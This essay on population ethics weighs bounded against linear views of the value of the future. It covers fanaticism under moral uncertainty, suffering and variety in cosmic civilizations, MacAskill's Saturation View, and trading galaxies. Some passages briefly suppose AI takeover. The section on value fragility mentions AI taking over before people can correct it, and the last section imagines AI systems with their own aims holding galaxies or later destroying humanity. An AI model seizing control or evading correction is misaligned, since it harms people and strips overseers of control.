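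On the linear view, this gamble is twice as good as the guarantee. On the view that values a future at g/(g + 1), the gamble is worth 0.095 and the guarantee is worth 0.5. If the person scales the two views to match for small amounts of good, the gamble wins once her credence in the linear view passes 29%. If she instead sets the best feasible future at 1 on both views, the gamble wins only if her credence in the linear view is more than 4 × 10²¹ times her credence in the other. Someone with a 40% credence in the linear view would therefore take the gamble on the first scale and not come close to taking it on the second.

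John replied that a ceiling seems arbitrary, and that it would be strange to find "written in the stars" that 10¹² people are wonderful but any more add nothing. MacAskill admitted that views with diminishing value are also very problematic and that he had no positive view he was excited about. Mogensen argued more formally for a ceiling, on the grounds that the standard axioms of expected utility require one when extended in the most natural way to gambles with infinitely many outcomes. But those axioms don't determine how high the ceiling is, and a ceiling far beyond civilization's reach makes no practical difference.

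Another participant, Lukas Gloor, suggested that common-sense utopia appeals to us partly because it gives existing people a future they want. If so, our reluctance to gamble may have little to do with a ceiling on value, and it isn't strong evidence that the ceiling is low. MacAskill and finm compare a guaranteed common-sense utopia with a 10% chance of a best-case future. They grant that intuition strongly favours the guarantee, but conclude that the intuition is mistaken.

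### Attempts to limit fanaticism

A person who still wants to avoid fanaticism could change how she combines the views, and Baker examines several ways to do so. One is the proposal, already discussed, to put a ceiling on every theory's values. Baker counters it by citing the philosopher Bradley Monton's point that there could always be one more orphan to help, whose well-being would matter just as much as the others'.

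Another proposal is to be more averse to risk. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, a cautious person might square the probability of a good outcome before multiplying it by the outcome's value. On the linear view, this person would give up common-sense utopia only for a chance of at least about one in 10¹¹ of the best feasible future, instead of one in 10²². That is much more cautious but still seems reckless, and a large enough prize would still justify the gamble at any probability that the rule does not reduce to zero.

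If the rule reduces small probabilities to zero, it also ignores unlikely disasters. It would then treat a lottery with a tiny chance of doom and a near-certain prize of one penny as a guaranteed penny.

Baker finds a third approach more plausible. It leaves each theory's own values unchanged but compares options on a converted scale that levels off at, say, 100. Suppose a moderate theory assigns 10 to one option and 5 to another, while a fanatical theory assigns them 5 and 1,000,000. Even with only 0.001% credence in the fanatical theory, the second option has the higher expected value, at about 15 to 10. After the conversion, the million becomes 100 and the first option scores higher, at about 10 to 5.

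This conversion hides real differences in what is at stake. In Baker's example, one option is worth 100,000 on a theory with 49% credence, and its rival is worth 10,000 on a theory with 51%. Both numbers convert to about 100, so the rival wins.

The same thing would happen with the wasteful and efficient civilizations. If we measure linear value in star systems, both score almost 100 after the conversion. The efficient one stays slightly ahead, but if it carried an extra one-in-a-million risk of extinction, even someone certain of the linear view would choose the wasteful one. This cure for fanaticism would also remove most of the linear view's influence over how to use the galaxies.

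Baker adds that a person may be unsure whether such caution is appropriate. Far more is at stake under the rule that maximizes expected value than under the cautious rule, so the original problem recurs when the person chooses between the two rules.

Baker also argues that some high-stakes theories would remain even if we excluded every theory we know is false. An amplified theory, which keeps another theory's judgements but multiplies the stakes, is hard to rule out because it fits our moral intuitions about particular cases just as well as the original theory does. Nor could we know that a theory is false just because its stakes exceed some limit, since we could as easily say the same of a theory with stakes slightly below the limit.

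Baker objects to equalizing the theories statistically because equal influence can itself be absurd. Someone might be evenly split between Peter Singer's demanding view of our duties to the poor and Dudeism, a tongue-in-cheek religion that tells people to take it easy. Intuitively, she should spend far more on helping others than on bowling and cocktails. But if the two theories have equal influence, her duties count for no more than her leisure. Equalizing over all possible choices softens this objection, because a theory can still have more at stake in one choice than in another, but no theory can have more at stake overall than its rival.

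Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) formally define fanaticism in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* and prove that maximizing expected value is fanatical in the most extreme sense. They propose replacing the average with a median, or with an average that leaves out extreme evaluations, and prove that the median avoids fanaticism altogether.

In Forethought's example, the median values are 0.77 for the safe option and 0.6 for the risky one, whether we fix the gap between extinction and the best future or compare the views in pairs. With only two views, though, the median is the value given by whichever view has more than half the credence. Choosing by the median therefore gives the same advice as My Favourite Theory and has the same faults, including the one in Gustafsson's case, where following the favoured view lowers expected value on every view.

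All of these remedies have serious drawbacks, which Baker takes as a reason to favour methods that do not average at all, such as bargaining, more than before. A less drastic response is to keep averaging when credences and probabilities are substantial and to distrust it when they are tiny. Neither a 70% chance of eutopia nor a one-third credence in the linear view is tiny, so fear of fanaticism is a poor reason to refuse that gamble, though it is a much better reason to refuse a gamble on a one-in-10²² chance.

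### How much the weights matter

Once dystopia is out of the picture, the two bounded views agree and the simple mixture of a and b is enough. With common-sense utopia at 0.8, the risky option is better when 0.65b is greater than 0.07a. If a and b add up to 1, this happens once b exceeds about 0.1. The threshold depends on how low the ceiling is:

| Bounded value of common-sense utopia | Bounded view's preference | Risky option wins if b is above |
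|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Risky, by 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.8 | Safe, by 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | Safe, by 0.205 | 0.24 |
| Almost 1 | Safe, by 0.25 | 0.28 |

People could reasonably disagree about whether b is 0.05 or 0.3, and in this mixed choice that disagreement can change the decision. With common-sense utopia at 0.8, the bounded term contributes more if a is more than about 9 times b. In the choice between the wasteful and the efficient civilization, a would have to be more than 5 × 10¹⁹ times b, so the same disagreement could not change the decision. A person can therefore leave the problem of comparing moral views largely unsolved in pure use choices, but often not in mixed ones.

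She may be able to ease the problem by choosing a safe option that keeps great futures possible. MacAskill uses "viatopia" for a society that can guide itself towards a near-best future, with very low existential risk and many possibilities still open. Suppose common-sense utopia had a bounded value of 0.8 and a 20% chance of later becoming eutopia, and otherwise stayed as it was. That chance would raise the break-even b from 0.10 to 0.18. If the chance were above about 72%, the safe option would be better on the linear view too, so the weights would no longer matter.

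## A vast civilization that contains some suffering

The wasteful and the efficient civilization were both free of suffering, so the bounded term hardly differed between them. On some bounded views, a vast civilization that contains even a little suffering may fall far short of the ceiling. The bounded term can then determine how the civilization should use its resources. Here the bads exist alongside an enormous amount of good, whereas in the gamble that included dystopia they were a separate outcome.

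### Subtracting first or capping first

Let one star system's worth of bads be the amount that cancels the good of one well-run star system on the linear view. A civilization with g star systems' worth of good and s of bads then has a linear value of (g − s)/10²². Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* distinguishes two ways a bounded view can combine the two totals.

Joint addition subtracts the bads from the goods and then applies the ceiling to what is left. If the goods outweigh the bads, the simple model gives

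(g − s)/(g − s + 1)

If the bads outweigh the goods, the curve is a mirror image and falls towards a floor of −1.

Separate addition applies a limit to each total and then combines the results:

g/(g + 1) − s/(s + 1)

This version is symmetric, because bads can subtract as much as goods can add.

Forethought illustrates the difference with a choice between 10 units of goods with 1 unit of bads, and 5 units of goods with no bads. In the simple model, joint addition gives 0.90 for the mixed outcome and 0.83 for the pure one, so the mixed outcome is better. Under separate addition, the mixed outcome falls to 0.41 and the pure one stays at 0.83, so the pure one is better. Going from 5 to 10 units of goods adds only 0.08, because their value is already near its ceiling, while the first unit of bads subtracts 0.5, because the curve is steepest at the start.

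### One star system in 10²²

Suppose a civilization produces 10²² star systems' worth of goods and one star system's worth of bads. Under separate addition, the goods contribute almost 1 and the bads subtract 0.5, so the future is worth about 0.5, just short of mostly-great. Removing the bads raises the future's bounded value to about 1, but raises the linear term by only 10⁻²². The linear term would contribute more to this gain than the bounded term only if b were over 5 × 10²¹ times a.

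This is a choice about how to use resources, but the bounded term still determines the result at any ordinary weights. The required ratio is the same as in the choice between extinction and common-sense utopia, because on this view removing one star system's worth of suffering matters as much as creating a good society where there would otherwise be nothing.

One part in 10²² of today's global wealth, which MacAskill puts at $400 trillion, would be about four millionths of a cent. In a larger universe, an even smaller share of bads would halve the value of the future, because separate addition responds to the total amount of bads and not to their proportion. At the top of Ord's range, with 10²³ stars within reach, one part in 10²³ would be enough.

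The shape of the curve matters less here than in the choice between the wasteful and the efficient civilization. With one star system's worth of bads, the vast civilization is worth 0.37 if both totals follow 1 − e⁻ˣ, and 0.57 if they follow the slow logarithmic function. The height of the ceiling matters more. If common-sense utopia is worth 0.8, an equal amount of bads subtracts 0.8 and leaves the civilization worth only 0.2. On a symmetric view, if a small amount of good is enough to come near the ceiling, a small amount of suffering is enough to remove most of the value.

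Giving bads extra weight doesn't change which term determines the result. MacAskill estimates that, under moral uncertainty, bads such as suffering should get roughly four to ten times the weight of goods. If each unit of bads counted ten times, removing one star system's worth of bads would gain 0.91 on the bounded view and 10⁻²¹ on the linear view.

Both terms favour removing the suffering, so they conflict only if removing it means losing something else of value. Suppose the efficient civilization contains one star system's worth of bads and the wasteful one contains none. The efficient civilization is still better by 0.49 on the linear view but is now worse by 0.5 on the bounded view. Without the suffering, a had to be 5 × 10¹⁹ times b for the two terms to contribute equally. Now they contribute almost equally when a and b are equal, and the wasteful civilization is better when b is 0.1.

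The mixture can require much larger sacrifices. With *b* at 0.1, a civilization of a million well-run star systems and no suffering is worth 0.9. The civilization with 10²² star systems' worth of good and one of bads is worth 0.45 + 0.1, or 0.55. It would therefore be better to leave almost every galaxy in reach unsettled than to accept one star system's worth of suffering among them. This holds while *b* is below one third. Someone who divides *a* equally between joint and separate addition would prefer the million star systems only while *b* is below 0.2.

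### When suffering is widespread

A civilization of this size might well contain far more suffering. Suppose it has 10¹⁸ star systems' worth of bads, or one for every 10,000 star systems' worth of goods, and a reform would halve the bads. The bads are now saturated too, so the reform raises the bounded term by only 10⁻¹⁸, but it raises the linear term by 0.00005. The linear term decides unless a is more than 50 trillion times b.

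The table shows how much each term gains from reducing the bads in a civilization with 10²² star systems' worth of good.

| Change in bads (star systems' worth) | Bounded term, separate addition | Bounded term, joint addition | Linear term |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 0 | 0.5 | 10⁻⁴⁴ | 10⁻²² |
| From 10¹⁸ to half as much | 10⁻¹⁸ | 5 × 10⁻²⁷ | 0.00005 |
| From 10¹⁸ to 0 | almost 1 | 10⁻²⁶ | 0.0001 |

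On separate addition, nearly all the bounded gain from eliminating 10¹⁸ star systems' worth of suffering comes from eliminating the last hundred or so. With equal weights, the linear term contributes more than the bounded term to the value of halving the suffering only if there is more than about 10¹¹ star systems' worth of it, which is about the same threshold as for goods.

Under joint addition, the changes in the table barely affect the bounded term, because the goods exceed the bads by so much that the term stays near its upper limit.

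Widespread suffering also reverses the earlier comparison, so that improving the future gains more than securing survival. With 10¹⁸ star systems' worth of bads, the two capped totals nearly cancel, so on separate addition this civilization is worth practically the same as extinction. Suppose again that the chance of survival is 80%, a surviving future has a linear value of 0.1, and b is 0.1. When surviving futures were free of suffering, securing survival gained 0.182 and perfecting the future gained 0.072. If they all contain suffering on this scale, securing survival gains only 0.002 and perfecting the future gains 0.79, with 0.72 of that coming from the bounded term.

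However, perfecting the future now requires removing practically all suffering from billions of galaxies, which may be impossible. If so, the bounded term stays close to zero whatever people do with the galaxies, and the linear term again determines which of the available uses is best.

Between these extremes, the better choice depends on the chance of success. Raising the probability of a future without suffering by one percentage point gains about 0.01a, while raising the linear value of the future from 0.10 to 0.11 gains 0.01b. If people could raise that probability by only one in a million, the same improvement in linear value would be worth more unless a were over 10,000 times b.

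### Objections to joint addition

Joint addition avoids this extreme concern with the last traces of suffering, but it has a problem that Forethought calls scale tipping. Suppose a civilization contains a million galaxies of suffering and just enough good elsewhere to cancel it. On joint addition, this future is worth no more than extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star leaves a net balance of one star system of good, which is worth 0.5 in the simple model and 0.8 on Forethought's figure. A change of about one part in 10¹⁸ turns a worthless future into a mostly-great one, although the million galaxies of suffering are still there.

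Such an exact balance would be a remarkable coincidence. But a choice can move the balance from one side of zero to the other without either outcome being that close to zero. If a reform turns a net bad of 10²⁰ star systems' worth into a net good of the same size, the bounded term rises from almost −1 to almost 1, while the linear term rises by 0.02. The linear term contributes more only if b is over a hundred times a. So on joint addition, the bounded term can decide a choice about how to use resources when the options differ in whether good or bad predominates.

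In the comments on MacAskill and finm's summary, a reader, OscarD, proposed what amounts to a variable value view to avoid scale tipping. On such a view, one more happy star system barely changes average well-being or the effect of population size, so it cannot greatly change the future's value. MacAskill agreed that this solves the problem and traced the idea to the economist Yew-Kwang Ng.

This remedy also changes which term decides, because average well-being does not saturate as the population grows. Suppose a fraction p of a vast population suffers, and each of these people is as badly off as each of the others is well off. The future's value is then proportional to 1 − 2p on both the variable value view and the linear view. If one person in 10,000 suffers and a reform gives half of those people good lives, both terms rise by about 0.0001. The weights would then determine which term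 contributes more.

Forethought also objects to any floor on disvalue. Suppose a world has a net 10¹⁸ star systems' worth of bads, which puts it almost at the floor of −1. A gamble offers an even chance of cancelling those bads or of filling all 10²² star systems with suffering. On joint addition, the gamble raises the expected bounded value from about −1 to about −0.5, because the bounded value can hardly fall further. The expected linear value falls from −0.0001 to about −0.5. On a mixture, the gamble is worse than the status quo if b is greater than a, but better at b = 0.1.

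### Objections to separate addition

The main objection to separate addition is that a vast civilization must contain almost no bads to have much value. Suppose that in every star system a civilization settles, the bads amount to a billionth of the good. One such star system has a bounded value of 0.5. As the civilization grows, its bounded value rises to 0.9999 at about 30,000 star systems, then falls to 0.5 at a billion and about 10⁻¹³ at 10²², even though life in each star system is as good as before.

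A defender of the view could adjust it so that both good and bad totals approach their limits more slowly. If each total reaches half its limit at 10²⁰ star systems' worth, about 1% of the civilization's resources can go to bads before the future loses half its value. But common-sense utopia is then worth only 10⁻²⁰, so the view no longer gives a reason to prefer that utopia to a wild gamble.

OscarD objected that it is hard to say whether the view should add up moments, whole lives, galaxies or something else. Suppose everyone in the vast civilization has a wonderful life with an occasional headache, and the headaches amount to a billionth of the good. Separate addition values the civilization at almost 1 if it counts whole lives, because none of them is bad, but at almost nothing if it counts moments, because the headaches then add up to 10¹³ star systems' worth of bads. Joint addition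 gives the same result either way, because it subtracts the headaches before applying the ceiling.

A floor also causes a problem here. Suppose a world contains 10¹⁸ star systems' worth of suffering and nothing good. Making the suffering a hundred times as great lowers the world's bounded value by only 10⁻¹⁸. Adding one happy person, a hundred-billionth of a common-sense utopia, raises it by 10⁻¹¹. On separate addition, making both changes therefore improves the world. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), which develops a newer bounded view that caps goods and bads separately, calls this the "cheap suffering" problem. It argues that any view with a floor has similar implications when combined with expected value.

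The extra suffering lowers the linear term by about 0.01, so under the mixture this particular trade is an improvement only if a is about a billion times b or more.

Letting bads subtract more than goods can add makes it rarer for suffering to count for little, but it makes the demand for purity stricter. If bads can subtract up to 3 while goods can add only 1, one star system's worth of bads subtracts 1.5, and the vast civilization is worth −0.5, which is worse than extinction. In *The Saturation View: responses to the comments* (2026), MacAskill still regards the best treatment of bads as an open question.

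If disvalue has no floor, enough suffering outweighs any amount of good, and even a small chance of a terrible future can make extinction look preferable. Beard and Kaczmarek point out in *On Theory X and What Matters Most* that if goods still have a ceiling, a very good population can become very bad just by growing, even when the proportions of good and bad lives stay the same.

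## A vast civilization with too little variety

On a bounded view, a vast civilization can fall far below the maximum value because it contains suffering. It can also fall short because it contains too few kinds of good, or none.

Suppose that machines turn every reachable star system into paperclips and nobody remains to experience anything. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives this example in *Value is Fragile*, along with a less obvious one in which an unconscious machine keeps making genuine discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy. Either future could span 10²² star systems. But in the simple model g measures good, not matter, so on views that value only flourishing lives, g is 0 and so are both terms. On those views, choosing between the paperclips and the wasteful civilization is the same as choosing between extinction and the wasteful civilization.

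In the simple model, however, the bounded term falls well below its ceiling only if the failure is almost complete. If a million star systems were well run and the rest of the universe were turned into paperclips, the term would still be 0.999999. The model adds up all the good before it applies the ceiling, so a million copies of one society count for as much as a million different societies. If a bounded view also counts variety, a civilization with too little of it can fill every galaxy with joy and still be far from the ceiling.

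### How the Saturation View works

MacAskill published a view of this kind in April 2026, based on joint work with Tarsney. Forethought's *The Saturation View* starts by comparing two worlds. In Variety, a vast number of people lead very good lives, and hardly any two are alike. Homogeneity has the same number of people, but each is a perfect copy of the best-off person in Variety.

MacAskill thinks Variety is better, although most theories in population ethics imply the opposite. The Pareto principle says that a change is for the better if it benefits some people and harms nobody. By this principle, Variety would improve if everyone were raised to the wellbeing level of the best-off person, with their lives still as different as before. The improved world would have the same number of people as Homogeneity, all at the same level. The two would then be equally good by Anonymity, the principle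 that only the number of people at each level matters. So Homogeneity is better than Variety, unless we reject one of the principles.

No society has yet faced such a clear-cut choice, but digital minds could make it a practical one. A civilization could find the mind that produces the most well-being per unit of energy and copy it as often as resources allow.

The Saturation View sorts experiences into types by their character, such as whether they are joyful or awed, visual or auditory, simple or complex. An experience's type does not depend on how good it is. The types form a landscape, with similar types close together and dissimilar ones far apart. Each good experience adds intensity in proportion to its well-being, most at its own location and less at nearby ones. As the intensity at a location increases, its illumination, or brightness, rises more and more slowly towards a limit. The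 value of a world is the total illumination from its good experiences minus the total from its bad ones.

Forethought illustrates this with a three-by-three grid in which a cell's brightness is x/(x + 1) at intensity x. An intense experience lights its own cell and the neighbouring ones. Endless copies of a single experience can light at most six cells, so that world's value stays below 6, while a world with experiences of every kind can come close to 9. In the full theory, each experience lights a much smaller part of the landscape. MacAskill suggests that nearing the limit would take trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience.

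On this view, the second of two identical blissful lives adds almost as much value as the first. Forethought contrasts this with the idea that identical experiences are one experience, which would make the copy worthless. Changing a trivial detail, such as the colour of an object in the background, makes practically no difference, because the altered experience is almost identical to the original.

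### A thousand regions of experience

Suppose the landscape has 1,000 equal regions and no light spills between them. Let each region's brightness be x/(x + 1), where x is its well-being, measured in star systems' worth. A fully lit region contributes 0.001, so the total cannot exceed 1.

A cosmic civilization produces 10²² star systems' worth of well-being, spread evenly over 50 of 1,000 regions. Each of the 50 contributes almost as much as it can to the bounded term, but the other 950 contribute nothing, so the bounded term is 0.05. A second civilization spreads the same amount over 500 regions, and its bounded term is 0.5. The linear term is 1 for both, so they differ only in the bounded term. Giving the first civilization a million times the resources would raise its bounded term by only about 2.5 × 10⁻²².

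Suppose that one type of experience yields more well-being per unit of resource than any other. On the linear view, the best civilization repeats that experience around every star. This civilization has a linear value of 1, but its experiences all fall in a single region, so its bounded value is 0.001. Suppose also that the experiences in the 500-region civilization are on average a fifth as efficient, so its linear value is 0.2. The repetitive civilization is then better by 0.8 on the linear view, while the varied one is better by 0.499 on the bounded view.

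The two civilizations tie when b is about 0.38, so the varied civilization is better at b = 0.1 and the copies are better at b = 0.5. If value per unit of resource has a fat tail, with the best type far better than the rest, the varied civilization's linear value approaches zero, but the break-even b falls only to about one third. Reasonable disagreement about the weights can therefore change the decision here, but not the choice between the wasteful and the efficient civilization.

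This conflict arises only if people must choose between variety and copies. If regions fill as quickly as x/(x + 1) implies, a civilization can have nearly all the benefits of both. A million star systems' worth of well-being brings a region to 0.999999 of its limit. Even at a fifth of the highest efficiency, filling 499 extra regions to that level would take only about one in four trillion of the reachable star systems, and the rest could hold copies. With so many stars to spare, a civilization would leave most regions empty only if its people didn't want more variety or couldn't imagine it.

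MacAskill prefers a version in which regions fill much more slowly, so extra copies keep nearly their full value until there are enormous numbers of them. The last column of the table shows the results if a region reaches half its brightness only at 10¹⁹ star systems' worth.

| Regions that share 10²² star systems' worth | Share of ceiling if half-bright at 1 star system's worth | Share of ceiling if half-bright at 10¹⁹ |
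|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.048 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | almost 1 | 0.5 |

When regions fill slowly, stars used for copies can't be used for variety, and scale matters again. With a tenth of the well-being, the 500-region civilization would reach only 0.083 of the ceiling instead of 0.33. If regions filled even more slowly, every region would stay far from its limit, making the view linear in practice, so a person's credence in it would belong in b.

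A lack of variety also strengthens the case for improving the future relative to securing survival. Suppose again that regions fill quickly, the chance of survival is 80%, b is 0.1, and a surviving civilization has a linear value of 0.1. If it lights 50 regions, its value in the mixture is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.055. Securing survival gains 0.011, while perfecting the future gains 0.756. Securing survival gained more under the simple bounded view at the same weights, but here it does so only if the surviving civilization would light at least about 880 of the 1,000 regions.

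How much variety the view requires also depends on whether it counts experiences or whole lives. MacAskill leans towards experiences. If the view counted lives, helping people with unusual lives could be better than helping people with ordinary ones, even if the ordinary people were worse off and would gain more. But counting experiences makes some monocultures acceptable. If the inhabitants of one planet had experiences in 500 regions, filling the galaxies with copies of that planet would score 0.5, the same as filling them with different planets whose experiences lay in the same regions. One reader of Forethought's replies to comments argued that repeating an improved Earth over and over is not obviously worse than a more diverse universe.

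### Whether eutopia is a narrow target

MacAskill infers that if the Saturation View is roughly right, eutopia is a very narrow target. A future could consist entirely of joyful and highly diverse lives and still achieve only a small fraction of the possible value. Forethought's example is a future with a wide range of lives inspired by or descended from human ones, but no AI or alien-like forms of life. A future might also lack variety because many groups independently settle on the same best life. If the best feasible future lights all 1,000 regions, a civilization must light more than 500 to be mostly-great and more than 900 to be a eutopia.

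Yudkowsky made an earlier argument from boredom, meaning our desire not to do the same thing over and over. In *Value is Fragile*, he imagines a mind with nearly all human values except this one, which would spend the rest of time replaying a single highly optimized experience. He does not expect intelligent minds to develop boredom on their own, because a mind with a fixed goal would explore only as much as was useful and then keep repeating the best option it had found. He thinks our wish for novelty for its own sake is a quirk of human evolution. He concludes that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless whatever shapes it inherits human values reliably and in detail.

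Katja Grace replies in *But exactly how complex and fragile* that small errors in an AI's values need not be so destructive. Yudkowsky's examples omit a value entirely, which she compares to describing a face without mentioning nostrils. A system that learned from many examples of human flourishing would probably make smaller mistakes, just as machine learning produces better faces than a written description would. Unless AI took over suddenly, people could also keep correcting it, and the outcome would depend on whether their corrections kept pace with its growing influence. Even if slightly mistaken values became permanent, she thinks we might recognize the result as a "wondrous utopia", though not the best one imaginable.

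Grace's reply convincingly answers the claim that any error would leave almost nothing of value. On the simple bounded view, her wondrous utopia would be worth practically 1 if it spread across the galaxies. Her reply is less effective against MacAskill's inference, because the same utopia might cover only 50 regions of the landscape. Learning from human examples wouldn't correct that mistake, since the examples all come from the part humans already know.

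Inheriting human values would be enough only if those values included an interest in very different kinds of life. Yudkowsky seems to think they do, since the future he hopes for is full of strange beings whose pleasures he can't empathize with.

MacAskill's inference also depends on how much of the landscape human-like experiences occupy and how quickly regions fill. If these experiences covered 950 regions instead of 50, a civilization that explored all 950 would be a eutopia. If regions fill slowly, the best feasible future reaches only half the ceiling, so a civilization that explores 500 regions achieves two thirds of the best feasible value.

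Nobody can look up the size of a region. Forethought advises readers to treat types, distances and sizes, for now, as mathematical structures that produce the desired moral judgements, and leaves open whether they correspond to anything independent. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects that someone who fits the map to their own intuitions will just get those intuitions back. It argues that variety matters because people discover what is worth wanting by living in different ways, which John Stuart Mill called "experiments in living". People who hold the linear view also have this reason to value variety, but only while there is more to discover about what is worth wanting.

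The Saturation View avoids the Repugnant Conclusion by assuming that barely good experiences, however numerous, can cover only a limited part of the landscape. A reader of Forethought's summary made a similar complaint about this assumption, finding it just as plausible that barely good lives come in more varieties than excellent ones. MacAskill defends the assumption by arguing that some experiences, such as creative insight or appreciation of the sublime, have no barely good version. He also thinks it can rest on the judgement that a future without anything truly wonderful would be a terrible loss. The first defence is weaker if the view is applied to lives rather than experiences, because a life can contain great joys and nearly equal suffering, so it can be full of variety yet barely worth living.

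### Variety that benefits nobody

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some people worse off and nobody better off. MacAskill replied that Variety is better because of the pattern of value in the world, not because each person gains. A strict Pareto principle would also rule out any value in art, knowledge or nature beyond their effect on people's well-being. He keeps a restricted version of the principle, under which a change that benefits some people and harms nobody is an improvement as long as the types of experience stay the same.

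Livermore defends a related view called heteric welfarism, which treats the diversity of subjective experience as valuable. On this account, diversity can help explain, in terms of welfare, why endangered cultures are worth protecting.

*The Reified Referent* develops Thornley's objection with an example of two sealed rooms. In one world, the being in the first room has a foot massage and the being in the second eats a wonderful meal. In another world, both eat the meal. All these experiences are equally good, and neither being will ever learn that the other exists. On the Saturation View, the first world is better, although each being is equally well off in both worlds.

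With only two beings, the difference would be tiny, because one extra meal hardly brings any region closer to its limit. But at cosmic scale, people might have to give up a great deal of well-being for variety. In the earlier choice between copies and 500 regions, the varied civilization is better when b is 0.1, even though it has only a fifth as much well-being.

If applied consistently, the objection also counts against other views. *The Reified Referent* acknowledges that nobody experiences the sum of everyone's well-being, and that people in two sealed rooms wouldn't feel any inequality between the rooms. It answers that a sum at least counts things present in the experiences, whereas similarity between strangers is not part of what either of them feels. One commenter replied that the experiences themselves don't determine whether we should add them up, average them or give priority to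 the worst off. The objection therefore seems decisive only for someone who already thinks that value is the sum of separate benefits to individuals.

Other readers don't find Variety better. One reader of Forethought's summary argued that people who prefer it count boredom twice, because they imagine that life among copies would be dull even though everyone's well-being in the example is already at least as high as in Variety. Another reader applied the same reasoning to torture, saw no appeal in varying it and wanted only less suffering. MacAskill's intuitions about torture are mixed, and he suggests a version of the view with many types of good experience but only one type of bad experience.

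He accepts that people without the intuition probably won't be persuaded, but asks them to imagine choosing a very long life for themselves. Most would want many wonderful experiences instead of endless repetitions of the single best one, even if they could never get bored. He argues that the same preference should apply across lives if the boundaries between people have no deep moral importance.

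In the comments on Forethought's replies, one reader imagined having no memory of past experiences. This reader would then always choose something amazing over something slightly less amazing, just as a forgotten film is as enjoyable on the twentieth viewing as on the first. This seems closer to Homogeneity, because the copies don't remember one another's lives. It suggests that much of the ordinary preference for variety depends on memory, though it doesn't refute someone who would still want their whole life to be varied.

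Someone unsure about the intuition can divide a between the Saturation View and the simple bounded view. With an equal split, the varied civilization is better than the copies only if b is below about 0.24, rather than 0.38. Someone who rejects the intuition entirely would choose the copies at any positive b that people would ordinarily consider.

### Copies in distant galaxies

On the Saturation View, the value of creating a life depends on how many similar lives exist elsewhere, including lives that nobody here can affect or observe. Forethought accepts this as unavoidable, because valuing variety means caring how lives compare with one another. It expects the effect to be small in ordinary cases. If no life in one population is similar to any life in another, the value of both populations together is the sum of their separate values. Even when populations overlap, the overlap has little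 effect until near-copies become extremely numerous.

The lives of the ancient Egyptians would therefore hardly affect what we should do now. But if trillions of perfect replicas of their society had already existed, MacAskill thinks it would be quite natural to prefer creating something new.

A reader of Forethought's summary objected that the Saturation View should have to pass tests involving enormous populations, because population ethics routinely uses them, as in the Repugnant Conclusion. On this view, if there were enough similar lives far away, a deeply happy life here would add almost no value, and we might never find out whether those lives existed.

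Suppose distant civilizations have already lit 400 of the 1,000 regions, including 200 of the 500 that ours would light. Our civilization then adds 0.3 to the value of the universe instead of 0.5.

If other civilizations have brought all 1,000 regions almost to their maximum value, the bounded term can hardly change. Like other views that cap the value of the whole universe, this one then behaves much like a linear view, except that rare experiences count for more. If other civilizations have produced a tenth as much well-being in one region as in another, adding well-being to the first counts about a hundred times as much under the curve x/(x + 1).

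In an infinite and sufficiently varied universe, every region might already hold infinite well-being, so nothing we did could make a difference. MacAskill concedes that we may well live in such a universe. He leans towards measuring intensity with hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely small quantities, so that another good experience still adds an infinitesimal amount of value. But in the mixture, any ordinary difference in the linear term would outweigh an infinitesimal one. A person could keep the bounded term relevant by applying the ceiling only to the variety within our own civilization, but the objection about stochastic dominance would then apply again.

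## Sharing out the galaxies

People who agree on settling the galaxies may still disagree about who should control them. Suppose survival is certain, everyone alive is secure, and nobody owns the distant stars yet. Someone with a bounded view might be content with a good society around one star, or a few. Someone with a linear view loses value in proportion to the number of galaxies that go to others, so the two can both gain by trading.

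Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives an example of such a trade between a majority with common-sense values and a minority of total utilitarians. The majority take the Milky Way and the minority take every other galaxy, so each group gets a future close to the best it could have.

Suppose, in the simple model, that each group starts with half of the 10²² reachable star systems and would use them perfectly by its own standards. If the bounded group keeps only the Milky Way's 200 billion or so stars and gives the rest to the linear group, the linear group's value rises from 0.5 to almost 1. The bounded group's value falls by 5 × 10⁻¹², and lowering its risk of extinction by one in 200 billion would make up for that loss.

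### Keeping one star system

In the simple model, a single star system is worth only 0.5, while a hundred are worth 0.99. For the loss of the galaxies to have little effect on the bounded term, humanity must keep somewhat more than one star, or the new owners must also produce some of what is valuable on the bounded view.

The table shows what happens if humanity keeps one well-run star system and others get the rest. The bounded term here includes the good that the new owners produce. The last column gives the value of the mixture when b is 0.1.

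| Use of the other stars | Bounded term | Linear term | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity keeps them and gets a tenth of the possible good | almost 1 | 0.1 | 0.91 |
| Others produce nothing of value | 0.5 | 10⁻²² | 0.45 |
| Others get a millionth of the possible good | almost 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.90 |
| Others get half of the possible good | almost 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Others produce 10²⁰ star systems' worth of bads and no good (separate addition) | −0.5 | −0.01 | −0.45 |

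A millionth of the possible good is enough to saturate the bounded term, so the linear term determines whether the gift is a mistake. If the new owners would use the stars five times as well as humanity would, giving them away is an improvement.

Suppose instead that humanity keeps the whole Milky Way, gets a tenth of the possible good out of it, and gives all the other galaxies to owners who produce nothing of value. The bounded term then falls by 5 × 10⁻¹¹ and the linear term by almost 0.1. For the two losses to count equally, the bounded term's weight, a, would have to be two billion times the linear term's weight, b.

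The new owners might be AI systems with aims of their own. If they would do nothing valuable with their galaxies, a peaceful settlement that leaves humanity one galaxy is almost as bad as a takeover on the linear view. On the bounded view, the settlement is close to ideal if it lasts. A 1% risk that the AIs later destroy humanity would lower the bounded term by about 0.01, far more than losing the other galaxies would.

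Human ownership may not be much safer on the linear view. Forethought doubts the common idea that humans, given time to reflect, would agree with one another but not with AIs or aliens. If the best use of a star is a very narrow target, shared human preferences are too vague to lead everyone to it. People would need some other reason to reach the same values, such as the strength of the arguments or the nature of good experiences, and that might lead AIs to those values too. Without it, two humans could end up wanting quite different things.

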